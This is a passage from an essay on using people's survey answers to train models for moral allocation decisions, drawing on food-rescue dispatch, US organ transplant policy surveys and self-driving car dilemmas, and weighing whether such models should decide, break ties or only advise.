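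Lee and colleagues planned to put the system into operation next. There seems to be no public account of the voting models ever directing real donations, so they can't be judged by how they worked in practice. Dispatchers at 412 Food Rescue came to use a simpler tool. Food Rescue Hero, which makes software for food charities, developed it after research with Lee. Its *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution* describes how the tool removes recipients that are closed or can't take the food, then ranks the others higher if they are nearby or haven't had a donation for a while. The dispatcher makes the choice. The description doesn't mention votes or models of individual people.

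Ridge reports in *People over algorithms*, an article for Food Rescue Hero, that deliveries to the quarter of recipients who had the fewest have doubled since the tool was introduced. There was no comparison group, and recipients selected for having few deliveries would probably have got more even without the tool.

A member of the WeBuildAI team later helped to fully automate food allocation. *Automating Food Drop* (2024) describes a platform that Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma built for an Indiana programme that redirects rejected truckloads of food to food banks. The goal is for each food bank to receive food in proportion to the number of food-insecure people it serves, without sending drivers too far out of their way. The designers stated this goal openly instead of learning it from people's choices.

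### How the US transplant network used its surveys

Committees working on organ policy have used pairwise comparisons as advice. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the rules for allocating donated organs in the United States, has been moving from rules that sort patients into categories to a single score for each patient. Somebody has to decide how much urgency, waiting time and other attributes contribute to the score.

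The network ran a survey on kidney allocation from January to March 2022. It covered 28 pairs of attributes, with each attribute presented as a kind of patient, such as someone who can no longer have dialysis or someone who has waited 10 to 15 years. Participants rated how much more important one was than the other, from 1 (equally important) to 9.

The method, called the Analytic Hierarchy Process, turns the ratings into weights. Suppose someone rates urgency three times as important as waiting time and six times as important as closeness to the donor hospital, and rates waiting time twice as important as closeness. The weights are then in the ratio 6:2:1, or 67%, 22% and 11%. If the ratings contradict each other, the method calculates compromise weights.

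These weights depend on the examples. Someone who has waited 15 years has a stronger claim than someone who has waited three, so changing the example could change the weight given to waiting time. Four days into the kidney survey, the network changed its description of a nearby patient to make clear that the other patient was a very long flight away.

Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys*, reports answers from 431 people, of whom 65% were transplant hospital professionals and 10% were patients or their relatives. Urgency mattered most to them, and closeness to the donor hospital mattered least. Larkin warns the kidney committee that this is not a public opinion survey and that the unadjusted results mostly represent hospital professionals. A second version of the results gives six groups equal weight, but only about 1% of participants were in the general public group, so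 about four people count as much as 280 hospital professionals.

The committee also had its members' own ratings, and federal law limited what it could choose. Larkin says its task was to consider all three and then select priorities to test. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata* (Larkin and White, 2023) reports that the committees then simulated the effects of different weights. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* describes a simulator that cut the time to simulate a year of allocation from over six hours to about 15 seconds. Its developers simulated 50,000 possible kidney policies and built a website where committee members could look for a balance between several goals. Members could therefore judge whole policies by their simulated results, which answers part of Flanigan and Si's objection to comparing single cases.

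The lung committee treated its survey in a similar way. Existing policy gave urgency two thirds of the weight and survival after the transplant one third. According to OPTN (2020) minutes, the survey suggested a different balance, and people's answers also differed greatly from existing policy on the importance of distance. OPTN minutes from two days later show that committee members went through the comparisons one by one and held informal polls rather than simply adopting the new weights. Valapour and colleagues write that the network set the weights for lungs using several rounds of "revealed preference" analysis, which infers weights from choices. The new system took effect on 9 March 2023, according to *Navigating the Future of Lung Allocation* (Hartwig, 2024).

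The surveys had no fixed weight in the decision in either case. They gave the committees a reason to question existing priorities, but the committees could still disagree. Alcorn adds in *Prioritizing Organ Transplant Allocation using AHP* that the network adjusted the role of surveys in policymaking after each survey.

### Why automate a moral decision at all?

Conitzer (2024), in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, notes that logic and reasoning under uncertainty have well-defined mathematical frameworks, but ethics has none that most people accept. A machine can learn from people instead, but people make moral decisions imperfectly. Conitzer nevertheless gives several reasons to expect AI systems to make decisions with a moral component, and discusses the risks of each.

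In a kidney exchange, for example, refusing to automate may not be an option. When two sets of transplants would save equally many patients, the algorithm needs some way to choose between them. A programmer who has it take the first set it finds is still making a moral decision, though without thinking about it, because this rule might favour patients who joined the list earlier or have lower ID numbers.

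The decision could also come from a committee or a lottery, so this argument isn't enough to justify using a survey. For cars, *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) rejects the idea that a machine has to simulate human moral reasoning to behave acceptably. It argues that machines can avoid moral mistakes without being moral agents, and proposes a way for designers to handle competing claims on the road. A learned model therefore has to be better than these alternatives, and several objections suggest that it isn't.

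### Is common opinion good enough?

A model copies any prejudice that most people share, such as the Moral Machine visitors' preference for sparing executives over homeless people.

Public opinion can also be a poor guide even when people aren't prejudiced. Rogowski and John (2024) question the use of preference surveys for allocating health care. According to Boerstler and colleagues' summary, they argue that the usual ways of combining people's preferences may not produce equitable or "socially valuable" outcomes. For example, most people might want to spend a health budget on a common minor illness that they expect to get themselves, even if this left a few patients with a rare and serious illness untreated. A model that represented these preferences perfectly would still produce an unfair allocation.

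The best reply is to let opinion decide only within limits. Lee and colleagues suggest restricting participants' control to what "public reason" allows, meaning principles that everybody can accept. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) propose combining programmed moral principles with learning from people's judgements, using kidney allocation as their test case. A survey could still help with questions the principles leave open. For example, a ban on considering social status doesn't settle how many years of life outweigh two dependents.

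This works only if people agree enough about the limits, and it gives a lot of power to whoever sets them. It also doesn't help with opinions that are acceptable but badly thought out. People often change their moral views after hearing other people's arguments, and a model fitted to answers from 2016 won't reflect any changes since then.

Human decision-makers also have prejudices, and theirs can be harder to find. If a linear model takes off points for obesity, anyone who sees its weights can object, whereas a committee member may penalize obesity without being aware of it.

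### Who chooses the features?

Designers decide which facts people may consider before anyone answers a question. Noothigattu and colleagues took their features from the Moral Machine's characters. Their model can give a profession a small weight, but no one first voted on whether the model should include professions.

The 2017 German ethics commission on automated driving forbade any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. It also forbade weighing victims against each other, though it allowed that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries in general may be justifiable. It put human life before animals and property. But the commission thought that a real dilemma between one human life and another depends too much on the situation for anyone to standardise the answer in advance.

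These rules would exclude gender, age, fitness and presumably social status, which are among the Moral Machine's nine factors. A model that follows them predicts visitors' choices less accurately. In the comparison by Agrawal and colleagues, giving all humans the same value instead of one for each type of character lowered accuracy from 73% to 63%. This loss is not a reason to reject the rules, because they are meant to stop cars from acting on some of the preferences that the more accurate model has learned.

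Leaving a feature out doesn't always remove its influence. A kidney model that omits age can still favour the young through years of life gained, since younger patients usually gain more. Some participants in the transplant network's survey thought it odd to compare a child with a patient who would benefit from a kidney for a long time, because a child usually would too. Lee and colleagues left out each recipient organisation's address and type because people might have guessed the clients' race, gender or age from them. But they kept the neighbourhood's income and poverty rate, which can give clues to some of the same traits.

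One reply is that people can also help choose the features. Freedman and colleagues asked people which features a policy should consider, and Lee and colleagues took theirs from interviews with people who worked with the charity. Researchers still decided which suggestions to keep, partly based on what data they had.

A more convincing reply is that every allocation policy has to choose which features to consider, as a committee does when it gives points for waiting time. Learned models are therefore not unusually arbitrary. But it is misleading to present their decisions as simply what people want, because people might have wanted something the survey didn't let them express.

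### Who answers, and who has to live with the result?

Most people who answer these surveys will never need a donated kidney or be in the path of a self-driving car about to crash. Patients made up 10% of participants in the transplant network's survey. Lee and colleagues' study included no one who ate the donated food. Staff at food pantries and shelters spoke on recipients' behalf because most recipients knew nothing about how the food reached them and the charity had no contact details for them.

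Weighting the answers can correct for groups that are too small in the sample, but it can't add people who are missing from it. If a group is tiny, like the four or so members of the public in the kidney survey, weighting also makes the results depend heavily on a few individuals. It also isn't obvious that the people affected should have most of the votes. Participants in the food project, including those from recipient organisations, mostly thought that the charity's staff should have the greatest influence, because they know the whole operation.

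Dispatchers and committees have the authority to decide, although they aren't representative either, and someone can replace them if they decide badly. Even a perfectly representative sample doesn't have that authority. Its members haven't heard each other's arguments or those of the patients, and a patient who thinks the members' answers were unfair has nobody to appeal to.

The transplant network suggests a better answer. Its committee can treat the survey of 431 volunteers as evidence, propose weights, publish them and invite comments. If the public then accepts the policy, it will be because of this process, so the network doesn't have to claim that the volunteers had a right to set the nation's kidney policy.

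### Are the answers considered ones?

Choices in a kidney allocation survey don't affect real patients, so some participants may think less carefully than they would about a real decision. The food project also showed that the way researchers ask can change which considerations come to mind. One of the charity's staff thought of everyday problems such as travel time when she compared recipients, but gave more weight to income and poverty when she wrote a rule. She eventually chose the model based on her comparisons because she judged travel time and the date of the last donation to be most important in practice.

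Asking people to confirm their choices doesn't seem to help much. In the second kidney survey by Boerstler and colleagues, a window showed participants which patient they were about to give the kidney to and let them go back. They changed their answer in fewer than 2% of cases, even for the difficult pairs on which they contradicted themselves between sessions. So most of these contradictions were probably not slips that people could notice straight away.

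Letting people inspect and revise their models seems more promising. One volunteer in the food project had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones. She decided while writing her rule that size shouldn't matter, then used new comparisons to check whether she could apply this consistently.

Real decisions aren't always more considered than survey answers. Food Rescue Hero says that on a busy day, a donation may go to the first organisation that picks up the phone. A survey gives people more time and keeps personal relationships out of the decision.

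Neither kind of answer shows how a rule will change people's behaviour. If urgent patients get more points, doctors have a reason to describe their patients as urgent. One participant in the kidney survey opposed giving urgency any weight for this reason, calling it "very prone to gaming". The ratings only show how much people value urgency, assuming that the records are accurate.

### Who is responsible?

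If a hospital denies someone a kidney because of a learned model, the hospital can say it followed the model, the programmers can say they followed the survey, and the participants can say they only answered a few questions about imaginary patients. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2023) warn that people can use machines as intermediaries to disguise or carry out questionable behaviour towards others. Averaging thousands of answers makes this easier because no participant chose the result.

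Written policies also raise the question of who is responsible for a decision. A nurse who follows the rules for a waiting list didn't write them, and we hold the organisation that adopted them responsible. We can do the same with a learned model if the organisation can change the weights, explain decisions to the people affected and correct mistakes. A hospital that buys a model it can't inspect or alter meets none of these conditions. The food project's prototype at least showed the dispatcher how each group had ranked a recipient and which features stood out.

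### Deciding, breaking ties or advising

How serious these objections are depends on what the model is for. It could make the decision itself, choose only among options that other rules leave tied, or advise a person who decides. One kind of advice is a warning that a decision departs from the person's own past judgements. The table shows where each objection applies:

| | Deciding | Breaking ties | Warning someone about their own past judgements |
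|---|---|---|---|
| Common opinion may be wrong | Yes | In ties | No, though the person's past judgements may be |
| Designers choose the features | Yes | In ties | Less, since the person sees the whole case |
| Participants aren't the people affected | Yes | In ties | No, since only the decision-maker's judgements count |
| Answers may not be considered | Yes | In ties | Less, if the model learns from real decisions |
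| Responsibility is unclear | Yes | In ties | Mostly no |

Letting a learned model decide is open to every objection, and the lack of time in a car crash is not enough to justify it. Noothigattu and colleagues would use their voting system only if a car can't avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle what to do. A car could instead follow a simple rule, such as staying on course, the most popular of the three impartial rules that Paulo and colleagues tested. Full automation seems easier to defend for frequent, small decisions such as food deliveries. If a food pantry misses out today, the system can make up for it next week, unlike when a patient misses out on a kidney.

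Using a learned model only to break ties prevents popular opinion from overriding a policy's main goals. In the simulated kidney exchange by Freedman and colleagues, the model could not reduce the number of transplants, but it made a large difference to some patients' chances of getting one.

How many decisions the model makes also depends on what counts as a tie. Suppose medical rules score patients from 0 to 100, and a hospital lets a model decide between patients whose scores are within one point of each other. If the hospital widens this margin to five points, the model makes many more decisions, even though it hasn't changed. A lottery could break the ties instead, without using anyone's opinion about personal features. To prefer the model, we need a reason to think that the features it uses are fair grounds for choosing between patients whom the medical rules treat as equal.

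**Advising** lets the person who decides use facts that the model doesn't have. Ridge's example is a dispatcher who knows that a homeless shelter is full because of the rain and needs more food than usual. Almost all participants in the food project were glad that a dispatcher would make the final choice from a list of twelve recipients, and most of the people interviewed about kidneys also wanted human oversight. Advice can be useful even when people reject it, because a committee that disagrees with a model has to work out why.

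Busy people may accept the model's first suggestion without thinking, and then take the blame for a decision that the model made in practice. An organisation could check for this by recording how often its staff depart from the model's advice, and by occasionally having them decide before they see it.

A warning based on someone's own past judgements avoids the question of whose values the model should represent. It could help a doctor notice that they are tired or have overlooked something. But even a fairly accurate model would raise many false alarms. Suppose a doctor mistakenly goes against their own considered judgement in 5 out of 100 decisions, and a model correctly predicts that judgement 90% of the time. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the model catches 4.5 of the 5 mistakes on average but also raises 9.5 false alarms in the other 95 cases, so only about a third of its warnings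 are right.

The model could warn the doctor only when its confidence is high. This should reduce false alarms, but it would also miss mistakes in close cases, where they probably do less harm. It wouldn't help a doctor who has changed their mind for good reasons. A doctor who used to hold heavy drinking against patients, and now thinks this was unfair, would get a warning whenever they acted on their new view, until the model had been trained on enough of their new decisions to reflect the change.
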